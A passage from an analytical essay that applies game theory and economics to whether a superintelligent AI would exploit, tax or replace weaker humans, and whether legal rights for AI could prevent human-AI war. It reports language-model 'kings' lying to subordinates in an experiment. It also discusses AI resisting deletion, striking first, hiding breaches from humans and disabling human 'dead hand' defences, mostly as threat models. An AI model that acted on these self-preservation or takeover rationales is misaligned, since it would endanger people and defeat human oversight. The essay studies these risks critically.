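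If any departure from this pattern sets off raiding forever, the best time for the weak agent to rebel is the quiet period, when it could get 5 instead of 3. It would get nothing afterwards, so it submits if its discount factor is at least about 0.955. The strong agent has no reason to depart from the pattern either, so the arrangement could last indefinitely.

#### Extortion

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can guarantee itself a multiple of its partner's gains by choosing its moves at random with the right probabilities.

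With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extorter who wants three times its partner's gains can follow these rules:

- After both cooperate, it cooperates with probability 11/13.
- After it cooperates and its partner raids, it cooperates with probability 1/2.
- After it raids and its partner cooperates, it cooperates with probability 7/26.
- After both raid, it raids.

This works because the rises and falls in the extorter's chance of cooperating must cancel out over a long game. Each change is measured from the extorter's last move, counted as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it raided. After mutual cooperation, the chance falls from 1 to 22/26, a drop of 4/26. If the extorter cooperated and its partner raided, the drop is 13/26. If the extorter raided and its partner cooperated, the chance rises from 0 to 7/26. With these payoffs, the changes cancel only if the extorter's average gain above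 1, the payoff from mutual raiding, is three times its partner's. The partner's strategy doesn't affect this ratio.

The partner does best by always cooperating, which gives it an average of 1.91 per round and the extorter 3.73. The partner could hold both of them to 1 by raiding every time, but it would get 0.91 less per round. An agent that learns which moves benefit it will therefore end up always cooperating with the extorter.

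An extortionate strategy does badly against another one. Each player would have to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both gain nothing. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found in 2013 that generous strategies tend to replace extortionate ones in evolving populations. People also resisted extortion in an experiment that Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski published in 2014. They refused to cooperate fully with extortionate programs, although this reduced their own earnings as well. The extortionate programs earned more than each of the people they played, but less than generous programs did.

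Neither finding is very reassuring about a superintelligence. It could extort humans while being generous to its equals. Human refusal would matter only if the superintelligence did much worse without our cooperation, and a wide capability gap makes that unlikely.

### Mistakes, reputations and death

Grim is convenient for calculating thresholds, but it can't recover from an accidental raid. When players sometimes made mistakes in the simulations by Hauser and colleagues, cooperation depended instead on win-stay, lose-shift. In a two-player game, a player using this strategy cooperates only if both players did the same thing in the previous round. After an accidental raid, both players raid once and then go back to cooperating.

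Tit for tat became famous by winning the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *A new preprint* (2025), which describes work to reproduce Axelrod's second tournament, reports that tit for tat did not win a much larger tournament with more than 250 strategies. The best way to retaliate depends on the other agents' strategies. The choice may make no difference to a very weak agent, because forgiveness can't help an agent that a mistake has already destroyed.

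One programmer has simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player's points are its power. Points affect a player's payoffs, and a player who runs out of them dies. A player who raids a non-aggressor first becomes known as an aggressor. Some players, called Opportunists, raid anyone weaker than themselves and play tit for tat with everyone else. Others, called Avengers, play grim but also attack known aggressors, even if the victim was someone else.

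The default version has 150 players, 60 of whom never attack a non-aggressor first. About 15 of these cooperative players (25%) survive to round 200, compared with less than 1% of the others. When 50 Avengers meet 50 Opportunists, about 25 Avengers survive on average and no Opportunists do. But without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes outlives everyone. Adding players who use tit for tat and open with a raid against known aggressors does not reliably prevent this. In a version with alliances, the cooperative players usually win even when others have a 50% chance of mistaking the victim of an attack for the attacker.

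The programmer concludes that cooperation is the safer choice, because an aggressive player can at best hope to be the only survivor, which is a 1% chance among 100 equal players. An agent already far stronger than the rest would have much better odds. The simulation also assumes that Avengers care about attacks on every player, whereas powerful AIs might not care about an attack on humans. Three quarters of the cooperative players die in the default version, and the overall survival rate doesn't measure how many of the weakest survive.

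The Opportunist strategy also does well in some mathematical models. Colnaghi and colleagues studied a second game, in which either player can do a job that benefits both, such as clearing snow from a shared road. Each would rather the other did it, but would rather do it alone than leave it undone. When the players were unlikely to meet again, evolution favoured those who played tit for tat with equals and superiors and always defected against weaker players, but tit for tat with everyone did better once another meeting was likely enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, strategies that treated weaker players differently almost never had an advantage.

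### Language models with unequal power

Researchers have begun to put AI systems in games of this kind. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a language model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round they could take money out, and whatever they left doubled, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed and the game ended.

In the basic version, all four agents had the same powers and could take up to $30 each. In the other versions, one agent moved last, after seeing what the other three had taken. This agent was either a "boss", who could also take up to $30, or a "king", who could take everything left. In the final version, the king also told the other agents how much was in the pool and could lie about it. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted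 all 12 rounds for the six models he analysed most closely.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. In these six models, kings who could lie misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to explain the results, because when Borah replaced them with neutral labels, GPT-4o still kept the pool going in every run and GPT-4o-mini still emptied it almost at once.

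Most of these kings were also hurting themselves, so this doesn't prove that powerful AIs exploit the weak whenever they can. An agent earned a third of what it took, plus a quarter of what remained in the pool after everyone had taken their share. Suppose the other three took $30 between them, leaving $90. A king who took $30 would earn $25 and the pool would refill, so he could earn $300 over the whole game. A king who took all $90 would earn $30 and end the game. His fallback payoff was zero, so the threshold for restraint was only about 0.17.

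The models could work this out when Borah asked them directly in a separate test, where all six preferred sustainable use to immediate seizure in at least 92% of questions. Some of the collapses may have been harder for a king to prevent, because the other agents also took too much. GPT-5's subordinates often reasoned that cooperating was futile when the king could take everything. In successful runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, as we would expect from a selfish player who knew when the game would end.

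Borah compared the models' first moves as king with those of 19 people who had played a single round of a similar game. The human kings took $18.16 on average, GPT-4o took $17.40 and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. The people had no later rounds to protect, so they must have held back for some other reason. The models did have later rounds, which gave them a stronger selfish reason to hold back.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the case that matters most for baseline rights, in which a strong agent would do just as well without the weak. A superintelligence would presumably avoid GPT-4o-mini's mistake and protect a resource it needed, but it might not need humans. All four agents were copies of the same model, so the king's advantage came entirely from the rules. The others could not talk, form alliances or punish him.

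Differences between models can put one of them at a disadvantage even when the rules treat them all alike. *When Agents Lie* (2026) describes repeated games in which language models announce what they intend to do before they act. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, a single Llama agent in a group of Claude agents earned 0.02, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. The Llama agent trusted the others' announcements, and giving it more information led to more exploitation. A single Claude agent among GPT agents earned the same amount as they did.

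The gap was smaller in games where keeping one's word did not directly benefit those who broke theirs, so this isn't a general law about mixed groups. But it does point to a weakness in any threat to stop cooperating, which is that the weak have to notice when the strong agent breaks the agreement. A superintelligence might be able to hide a breach from humans until it was too late to respond.

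## When leaving the weak productive pays more than taking everything

Humans who could not detect or punish a breach might still be safe if a superintelligence wanted what they would produce in the future. A thief who takes a farmer's whole harvest may get no second one, because farmers who expect to lose their crop have little reason to plant it. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues on this basis that even a superintelligence that cared nothing for people would usually not take everything.

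In Thompson's example, an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc that humans own, which it can buy or steal. Thompson then removes the humans' defences one at a time.

### When humans can punish theft or move away

At first humans have a government strong enough to punish the AI, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity and computing power. Suppose the AI gets 4 by buying the zinc, 10 by stealing it, and −5 if it steals and humans punish it. It will buy only if it expects punishment. Suppose also that an unpunished theft would leave humans 6 worse off. If punishing the AI would leave them only 3 worse off, they will do it, so the AI buys. If punishing it would leave them 8 worse off, they won't, and the AI steals because it can foresee this.

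Thompson accepts that humans might put up with some theft, just as societies put up with some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. An AI could exploit this by keeping each theft small. If humans lose 3 each time they respond, they have no immediate reason to punish a theft of 2, but a hundred such thefts would take 200. Humans would have to punish some small thefts at a loss to deter later ones. Thompson's game has only one round, so it doesn't cover this.

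In the second case, the AI is too strong for any government, but it has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. Humans can move some of their production to a rival that takes less, perhaps because it has less use for zinc. The AI may then prefer to skim, taking enough to profit but not enough to drive people away. This resembles Charles Tiebout's 1956 theory of local governments that compete for residents.

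The option to leave protects only what people can take with them, which includes their labor and some machines but not mines or fields. An AI that no government can restrain might also be able to close its borders. Even if people could leave, its rivals might not want them, or might agree not to compete for them. Thompson covers blocked exits and colluding AIs in his third case, where humans effectively face a monopoly.

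### A monopolist that taxes

The economist Mancur Olson studied why some dictators don't loot their countries. A bandit passing through takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles and keeps the others out can expect a share of whatever the inhabitants produce in future, so he gains more by taxing them and leaving them enough to keep working. Olson called such a stake in a society's output an encompassing interest, and Thompson thinks a dominant AI would have one.

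Let *S* be what the AI gains by taking everything now, *T* its yearly take under restraint, and *s* what is left to take each year after plunder. (*T* stood for the payoff from betrayal in the earlier threshold for repeated dealings, but the condition has the same form.) Restraint pays if

discount factor ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the threshold for the discount factor is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 60 in total and plunder is worth 28, of which 10 comes at once and 18 later. With a discount factor of 0.3, taxing is worth about 8.6 and plunder about 10.9. The same condition applies to skimming, where *s* is what the AI can still take after people have fled.

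Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can restore itself from backups, so most of its existence lies in the future. An AI that expected a rival to overthrow it next year would be less patient.

An AI also has less reason to protect human output if it has to share that output with other AIs. Suppose two AIs tax the same people. Each gets 3 a year if both hold back, but whichever plunders first gets all 10, and they split the remaining 2 a year afterwards. The minimum discount factor at which restraint is worthwhile rises from 0.5 for a single AI to about 0.78 for two and about 0.92 for five.

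*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes a historian's account of plunder by a body with no interest in keeping its victims productive. The Portuguese Inquisition seized all its victims' assets and used the money to find more victims. Many of them were merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. The king and the nobility could do little to stop it, although the country was losing its commercial class.

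Thompson suggests that a monopolist could limit its own power by fixing its tax rates, following due process before taking anything, or capping its share, because people who expect to keep more will produce more. Suppose a cap of one half raised human output from 10 to 14, so that the AI got 7 a year instead of 6. Both sides would gain, and the cap would resemble a right. But nobody could make the AI keep to it, and the AI would also gain more by robbing richer humans. With *S* at 14, *T* at 7 and *s* still at 2, the threshold rises to about 0.58.

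### Payment in advance

In Thompson's fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims on the same people. So it has no reason to keep them productive. Thompson adapts Peter Leeson's model of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

Humans move first. If they produce a surplus, the AI takes it. If they produce only enough to live on, there is almost nothing to steal, so the AI either ignores them or pays in advance for zinc they will produce later. Let *E* be the AI's gain from the purchase once the zinc arrives, and *I* its gain from ignoring humans and doing something else. The AI pays in advance if its discount factor for the wait is at least *I* / *E*. If *E* is 5 and *I* is 4, the threshold is 0.8. Humans then deliver the zinc, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have.

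Nobody needs to organise this refusal to produce, since anyone who made a surplus alone would lose it. Thompson describes humans as worse off here than under a monopolist, but his payoffs suggest they are better off, because the AI either pays them or leaves them alone, whereas the monopolist takes part of their output and gives nothing back.

This surprisingly good result depends on what the AI cannot do in the model. It can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, but a real AI could seize the mine and send in its own machines. It could also threaten to kill anyone who refused to dig. On the day of delivery, it could take the zinc and take back whatever was left of its payment. In the model, the AI does humans no harm by ignoring them, but a real one with no use for humans might still want their land.

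### When the AI can replace the people it taxes

Thompson assumes that *s* is smaller than *T*. People who have lost everything have little means or incentive to produce, so the AI has less to take in later years. But an AI that takes everything also gets the land, energy and matter that people were using, so its income after plunder should include whatever it can earn from these resources without humans.

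Suppose that makes *s* equal to 7, while *T* is still 6. Plunder then gives the AI more this year and in every later year. The threshold is 4/3, which the AI cannot meet however patient it is. The danger begins before *s* overtakes *T*, since the threshold is already 0.8 when *s* is 5 and about 0.98 when *s* is 5.9.

Replacing humans would probably require a large investment first. Suppose the AI has to spend 20 on machines in the year it takes everything, and earns 7 a year from the following year on. If it takes everything without buying the machines, it still earns only 2 a year.

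| Discount factor | The AI's best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Take everything and accept a lower income later |
| From 0.5 to about 0.94 | Tax humans |
| Above about 0.94 | Take everything and replace humans with machines |

With these numbers, humans are safe only if the AI is moderately patient. An extremely patient AI is a greater threat to them, as is also the case when they rely on a single act of retaliation. Thompson gives reasons to expect a superintelligence to be extremely patient. If it can eventually do better without humans, those are reasons to worry.

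The AI could keep taxing people while it built the machines. If it expected to finish in thirty years, it would have a reason to keep humans productive until then. Humans who saw this coming might try to sabotage the work, which would give the AI a reason to move against them sooner.

Salib and Goldstein mention a possible defence, a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources an AI wanted if the AI took over. Like any sabotage, it would protect humans by lowering *s*, and it would work only if the AI believed it couldn't disable the system first.

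### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

Thompson argues that humans would remain worth taxing because of comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at making zinc and still leave the work to them, because it could use its processing power for something more valuable, such as designing nanomachines.

Suppose an AI needs both designs and server repairs. The table shows how many of each the AI and a human could complete in an hour spent only on that task.

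| | Designs | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 |
| Human | 1 | 2 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up 5 designs for every repair it makes, while the human gives up only half a design. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs. Both gain if the AI gives the human 2 designs per repair. In an hour, the human gets 4 designs instead of making 1, and the AI gets two repairs for 4 designs instead of giving up 10 to make them itself.

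However, the AI will never give more than 10 designs for the human's hour, and the argument doesn't ensure that this is enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays Betty $300 to do them because her half hour is worth $500. If Betty needed $600 per client to cover her rent and food, she would still have the comparative advantage in tax returns, but she couldn't live on what Alice would pay.

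The same thing could happen to the human in the table as the AI improves. Suppose the energy needed to keep a human alive for each hour of work could instead run the AI for a hundredth of an hour. At first, keeping the human alive benefits the AI, because two repairs save it a tenth of an hour, ten times what the human's upkeep takes.

Now suppose the AI improves until it can produce 1,000 designs or 1,000 repairs in an hour. A repair now takes the AI as long as a design, but takes the human only half as long, so the human still has the comparative advantage in repairs. But the human's two repairs an hour save the AI only 0.002 hours, while the human's upkeep still takes energy that could run the AI for 0.01 hours. The AI would give at most 2 designs for the human's hour, and the energy could produce 10. In this example, a human becomes a net burden once the AI can make more than 200 repairs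 an hour.

### What economists expect to happen to wages

Recent economic models mostly support this distinction between having work and earning a living from it. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models the long run of an economy where computers can do every kind of work and computing power grows without limit. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy production, and "supplementary" if it can, as with crafts and perhaps hospitality. He proves that computers eventually take on all kinds of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them.

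Restrepo points out that if AIs did some kinds of bottleneck work and humans did the rest, as comparative advantage might seem to imply, the economy would become unbalanced, because the AIs' output would keep growing while the humans' stayed the same. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it can produce both goods, and the price of each good is the amount of the other that the larger partner would give up to make it. In the example with designs and repairs, the human would earn the full 10 designs for two repairs.

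The best wage a human could hope for from an AI is the full value of the work to the AI. At that wage, the AI gains nothing by hiring humans instead of doing the work itself, so trade gives it no reason to keep them alive. Trade gives it a reason only if it pays them less or taxes them.

Wages in Restrepo's model can never exceed the value of the computing power that would do the same job, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero as computing power grows. He cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that all computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. On those figures, ten billion people would contribute about one part in 10²⁶ of total computing power. An AI that rich might think that even a tiny risk of human sabotage outweighed everything it could earn from us.

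Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, because otherwise some of them could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He notes that this proof fails if the zone has to compete with the rest of the economy for scarce land or energy, though he expects AI to increase the supply of both. The proof also assumes that the people in the zone can keep their land and tools, which they could not count on if a superintelligence were deciding whether to take everything.

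*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay from Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, relies on land being scarce. It uses a standard formula in which output depends on labour, capital and land. Suppose output rises by 0.6% for a 1% increase in labour, 0.3% for a 1% increase in capital and 0.1% for a 1% increase in land. If AI multiplies the workforce and the stock of capital by a thousand, but land and technology stay the same, wages fall by half. If it multiplies only the workforce, wages fall to about 6% of their former level.

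The essay acknowledges that better technology could offset this for many years. But productivity growth of even 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible, so progress must eventually slow. In the past, starvation kept wages from staying below subsistence by reducing the number of workers. AI workers would remove that limit if they needed less energy than a person for the same work. The essay's guess is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

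The fall might be abrupt. In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says that wages probably benefit from automation up to some threshold and then suddenly collapse. He concludes that the economy could run perfectly well without people.

Wages can also fall a long way before anyone loses a job. In one simulated market in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), all fourteen human workers kept their jobs after AI firms entered, but specialists' wages fell by 30% and coordinators' by 46%. In another market, specialists kept working but coordinators became unemployed. Humans remained worth hiring only if they could compete at a wage at least as good as their best alternative.

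Even so, people need not starve. In the Epoch AI essay *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) agree that wages may collapse below subsistence, but they think most people would be much better off because they would also have other income, such as returns on investments. That hope is reasonable if property remains secure, but it can't explain why a superintelligence would respect people's property. The essay acknowledges that humans might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

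### How long humans might stay useful

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, but they accept that these rights would not protect humans who had nothing to offer. They think humans may have something to offer for longer than many people expect. AIs could want resources that humans own, and buying them would avoid the destruction of a war, although this reason to trade would disappear once the AIs had bought what they wanted. Humans might also remain better at various jobs, because training data is hard to get for some tasks and robots may stay less dexterous than people. AIs trained on human writing might even come to prefer that people do certain things.

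Even if AIs surpassed us at everything, trade could continue because of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers more efficiently than people can, but controlling repair robots would take computing time away from finding primes. It might therefore hire people to do the repairs in exchange for something it could produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine.

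Whether an AI would gain more by leaving humans productive than by taking everything depends on which resource it is short of. If it is short of energy, humans are competitors, because they need energy to live and use it less efficiently. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". If it is short of computer chips, humans are not competitors in the same way, because they don't need chips to live. A human who saves the AI 0.002 hours of chip time is worth hiring, as long as energy is plentiful and the AI has no better use for it. In that case, making the AI more intelligent would not end the trade.

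This is a good reply to the claim that humans must become worthless as soon as AI can do everything better. It is less convincing over the very long periods that matter to a patient AI. An AI with plenty of energy but too few chips has good reason to keep building chip factories until energy or land becomes scarce. Humans would stay useful for longer if chips remained unusually hard to make, or if the AI could get energy more easily in space than by covering Earth with solar panels.

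People might also earn more as machine-made goods became cheaper. Farming and manufacturing became so efficient in the twentieth century that their shares of the economy shrank, while the share of work that still needed people grew. Salib and Goldstein think something similar could happen with AI. But by Restrepo's reasoning, nobody would pay a person more than the cost of the computing power that could do the same job.

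Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss Restrepo's work alongside the common comparison of humans with ants. Even if ants could do useful work for us, that work would have to be worth the space they occupy, and people build houses on anthills without working out what the ants could have done for them. Some people argue that a superintelligence would trade with us even if we were as weak as ants, because it would always have better uses for its own time, but this argument leaves out the value of the space we occupy.

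### Survival without rights

Even if humans remain worth taxing, Thompson's argument supports much less than baseline rights for them. He accepts that his monopolist could enslave people. It would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract, and he thinks its self-interest would protect its slaves from pointless cruelty. By the same reasoning, it would use any cruelty that increased its profit.

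The AI also wouldn't profit from keeping everyone alive. Suppose each worker produces 10 units a year and needs 4 to live, so the AI can take 6. A person too ill to work also needs 4 but produces nothing. The AI would have a reason to support that person only if neglecting the sick made other people work less. It could also reduce the human population to whatever size was most profitable. Farmers similarly keep their animals fed and healthy, and slaughter them, because doing so makes money.

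Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. Fewer conditions are needed if the AI is indifferent to human output. An AI that does better without humans will take everything however patient it is. Threatening to stop producing won't help, and neither will moving away if every rival AI is in the same position. Of the defences in Thompson's models, only the power to punish would still work.

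Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them through a side effect of its work, such as pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to do less damage if the deal were easy enough to define and enforce, and that they would try harder to find a way to pay as the damage grew. But an AI that wants nothing humans have would not want their payment. If it did want something of theirs, it could take it. It would accept regular payments instead only if they were worth more to it than what it could earn after taking everything.

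## Which legal rights could keep peace between humans and AI systems

A superintelligence that does better without humans has no reason to trade with them. Less capable AI systems might gain a lot from trade, but current law gives them no secure way to do it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that this lack of secure trade makes war between humans and AI systems more likely, and that humans could make themselves safer by giving AI systems certain legal rights. Baseline rights would restrain a strong AI to protect weaker humans, whereas this proposal has humans restrain themselves first, while they still write the law, in the hope that AI systems will then find it worthwhile to keep the peace.

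### Why present law favours attacking first

The law treats an AI system as property. Its owner may copy, alter or delete it, and police and courts will back the owner against anyone who interferes. The system has no legal rights or duties, however capable it is. A corporation isn't human either, but the law counts it as a person, so it can own things, make contracts and sue in its own name. Some American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have passed laws that deny AI that status.

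An AI company has a strong incentive to use its power as an owner to delete a system and replace it with one whose goals are closer to its own. If a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, keeping the first one wastes expensive computers. But the system can't pursue its goals once it is deleted, so it has a reason to resist. The company would get all the benefit of shutting it down and bear only part of the risk. The AI would expect the police and the government to side with the company, so it might treat everyone as an enemy.

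Salib and Goldstein think each side would try to disable the other permanently. An AI that killed one chief executive would still face the rest of humanity, and humans who disabled an AI for a week would face it again. They set out the choice as follows, with the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI holds back | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

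These are the payoffs of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma multiplied by a thousand. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. Repeated meetings can sustain cooperation in the ordinary game, but here a successful attack leaves the victim unable to punish it later.

The numbers are illustrative and rest on the assumptions that striking first is a large advantage and that war destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over. The model also has only two players, all humans and all AI systems. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, including some in which each side would keep the peace if it expected the other to. They choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Using the hardest case is a fair way to test a remedy, but it doesn't establish that present law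 would lead to war.

### Why threats of punishment would fail

Governments usually deal with dangerous people by forbidding certain acts and punishing those who commit them. An AI that expects humans to delete it has little reason to fear punishment. If it attacks and fails, humans will delete it, which it expected anyway, and if it succeeds, nobody will be left to punish it.

A penalty deters only those who have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein therefore think that legal duties for AI systems can work only after the systems have rights. A court could fine an AI that owned property, or bar it from certain kinds of business, as it might disbar a dishonest lawyer. It could also match the penalty to the offence, which is impossible when the offender expects the harshest penalty whatever it does.

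### Why a right not to be shut down isn't enough

People who worry that AI systems might suffer often propose rights against the worst treatment, such as arbitrary deletion or forced changes to a system's goals. Salib and Goldstein call these wellbeing rights. They resemble laws against cruelty to animals, and they would still let an owner make an AI work for the owner's purposes all day.

Humans can exploit the AI or leave it alone, and the AI can attack or obey. In one hypothetical example, the rights shift a payoff of 1,500 from humans to the AI when humans exploit it and it obeys.

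| | Humans exploit | Humans leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An exploited AI now does better by obeying than by attacking, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, so war is no longer the equilibrium. But this peace depends on exploitation. If humans became kinder and left the AI alone, they would be in danger, because it could get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by obeying.

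The arrangement also fails if the numbers change slightly. The AI obeys only if the rights give it more than 1,000, and humans keep exploiting it only if they have more than 3,000 left. The rights divide the payoff from a successful one-sided attack, so that payoff must be more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that if it is 3,999, no transfer is large enough for the AI and small enough for humans, so the rights no longer produce a stable peace even though war has become less profitable.

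Even so, with these numbers the rights make an attack less likely in this case. Suppose the transfer is 1,200. Exploiting an obedient AI now gives humans only 2,799, so they would rather leave it alone. But an AI that expects to be left alone will attack, and humans who expect an attack will not leave it alone. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, and the AI attacks about 17% of the time. That isn't safe, but without any rights the AI attacks every time.

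The more serious weakness is that the AI may not believe humans will keep their promise. Everything wellbeing rights give the AI is taken from humans, so the more generous the rights are, the more humans would gain by withdrawing them. An AI that expects humans to do so faces the payoffs in the first table again, and its best choice is to attack now. Humans who expect the AI to grow stronger have a further reason to break their promise early. Rights that made both sides richer would be more credible, because humans would lose something by withdrawing them.

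### How many small contracts could outweigh one attack

Two people who trade without a court face a prisoner's dilemma. The buyer does best by taking the goods without paying, and the seller by taking the money without delivering. In Salib and Goldstein's example, cheating an honest partner is worth 5 and an honest exchange is worth 3 to each, so they may never trade. Courts solve this by making whoever breaks a contract pay compensation and legal costs. That lowers the value of cheating to 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

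A contract can't directly prevent war between humans and an AI, because if one side broke a promise not to destroy the other, there would be no court left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. Today the other party could take the vaccine and withhold the computing time, and the AI's owner could confiscate that time or forbid the exchange.

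Suppose each such exchange is worth 3 to each side, and a successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that contract rights can make peace the better choice even for two sides that care only about their own goals. Humans would also lose by withdrawing these rights, which makes their promise to respect the rights believable.

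They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. That holds only for very patient agents. With a discount factor of 0.999 per exchange, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3,000 today, so no number of them can outweigh the attack. The discount factor has to be above 0.9994. How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade daily, each need only value a payoff a year away at about 80% of its face value. If they trade once a year, each can discount the future by no more than about 0.06% a year.

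Salib and Goldstein expect contract rights to make billions of agreements possible, in which case most agents would be patient enough to keep the peace. But two other assumptions also favour peace.

In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real AI would probably keep its earlier earnings, so it would compare the gain from attacking with the gain from future trade. Trading would then be better than attacking only while at least 1,667 exchanges remained. An AI that expected humans to have something to sell for only another 1,000 exchanges would get 3,000 by continuing to trade and 5,000 by attacking. Salib and Goldstein say that the game must have no fixed last round.

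The AI's choice also depends on what it can earn after it wins. Suppose the 5,000 covers only what it seizes, and it can then earn 2 on its own in the time each exchange would have taken. Each exchange brings it only 1 more than it would earn alone, so it takes over 5,000 exchanges for trade to outweigh the attack. If it can earn 3 on its own, trade never outweighs the attack. Contracts don't remove this earlier problem of a high fallback payoff.

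### Peace still requires trust

Both sides might attack even when trade is worth more than attack. An AI that is sure humans are about to attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by offering to trade, so mutual attack and mutual trade are both equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others will cooperate.

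How much doubt peace can survive depends on the value of trade:

| Exchanges expected | Value of trade to each side | Trade is better if the chance that the other side attacks is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | about 91% |

At 1,667 exchanges, trade is barely better than attack, so even slight suspicion could start a war. Peace can withstand much more suspicion if both sides expect to trade profitably for a long time.

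Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs legal rights could help keep the peace as a signal, even if the law had no other effect on behaviour. If humans granted rights before any AI was dangerous, they would give up the profits from making weak systems work for nothing. An AI could treat this sacrifice as evidence that humans meant to keep the peace, whereas an announcement alone would prove little.

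They also cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. In a review of studies of countries, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict.

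This evidence is encouraging about contracts between parties who need each other. But the Indian traders and Israeli voters dealt with people as capable as they were, and no group in these studies could easily have replaced the other. The trial also measured votes rather than decisions to attack.

### How dependence changes the choice

Another writer has extended the model to AI systems that already run parts of the economy when they become dangerous. In these versions nobody needs to count exchanges, because a war would destroy things both sides rely on. The table shows what an AI gets if humans hold back or, in the last two rows, if the company that built it does.

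| Situation | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| AI manages supply chains and power grids, but humans run the plants | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| AI relies heavily on human workers and infrastructure | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| New AI that relies on the company that built it | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Older AI that could survive without that company | 5,000 | 4,000 |

With some dependence, as in the second row, the AI still does better by attacking. With heavier dependence, the game becomes a stag hunt. Under the payoffs used for the third row, the AI should keep the peace unless it thinks humans are more than 67% likely to attack, and humans should keep the peace unless they think the AI is more than 80% likely to attack.

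All these numbers are illustrative, so they can't be used to estimate how much dependence would be enough. In the last two rows, the same AI goes from preferring peace to preferring war as it finds other computers, partners and sources of money. Contract and property rights would help it find them, so the rights that make trade possible could also end the dependence that made peace attractive.

### Which rights the AI systems would need

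A right to make contracts does little for an AI on its own. If anyone could confiscate what the AI earned, it would have no reason to trade, so it also needs the right to own property. If people could destroy it without legal consequences, they could use that threat to force it into agreements, so it needs the right to sue those who harm it (a tort claim). To use any of these rights, it must also be able to get a fair hearing in court.

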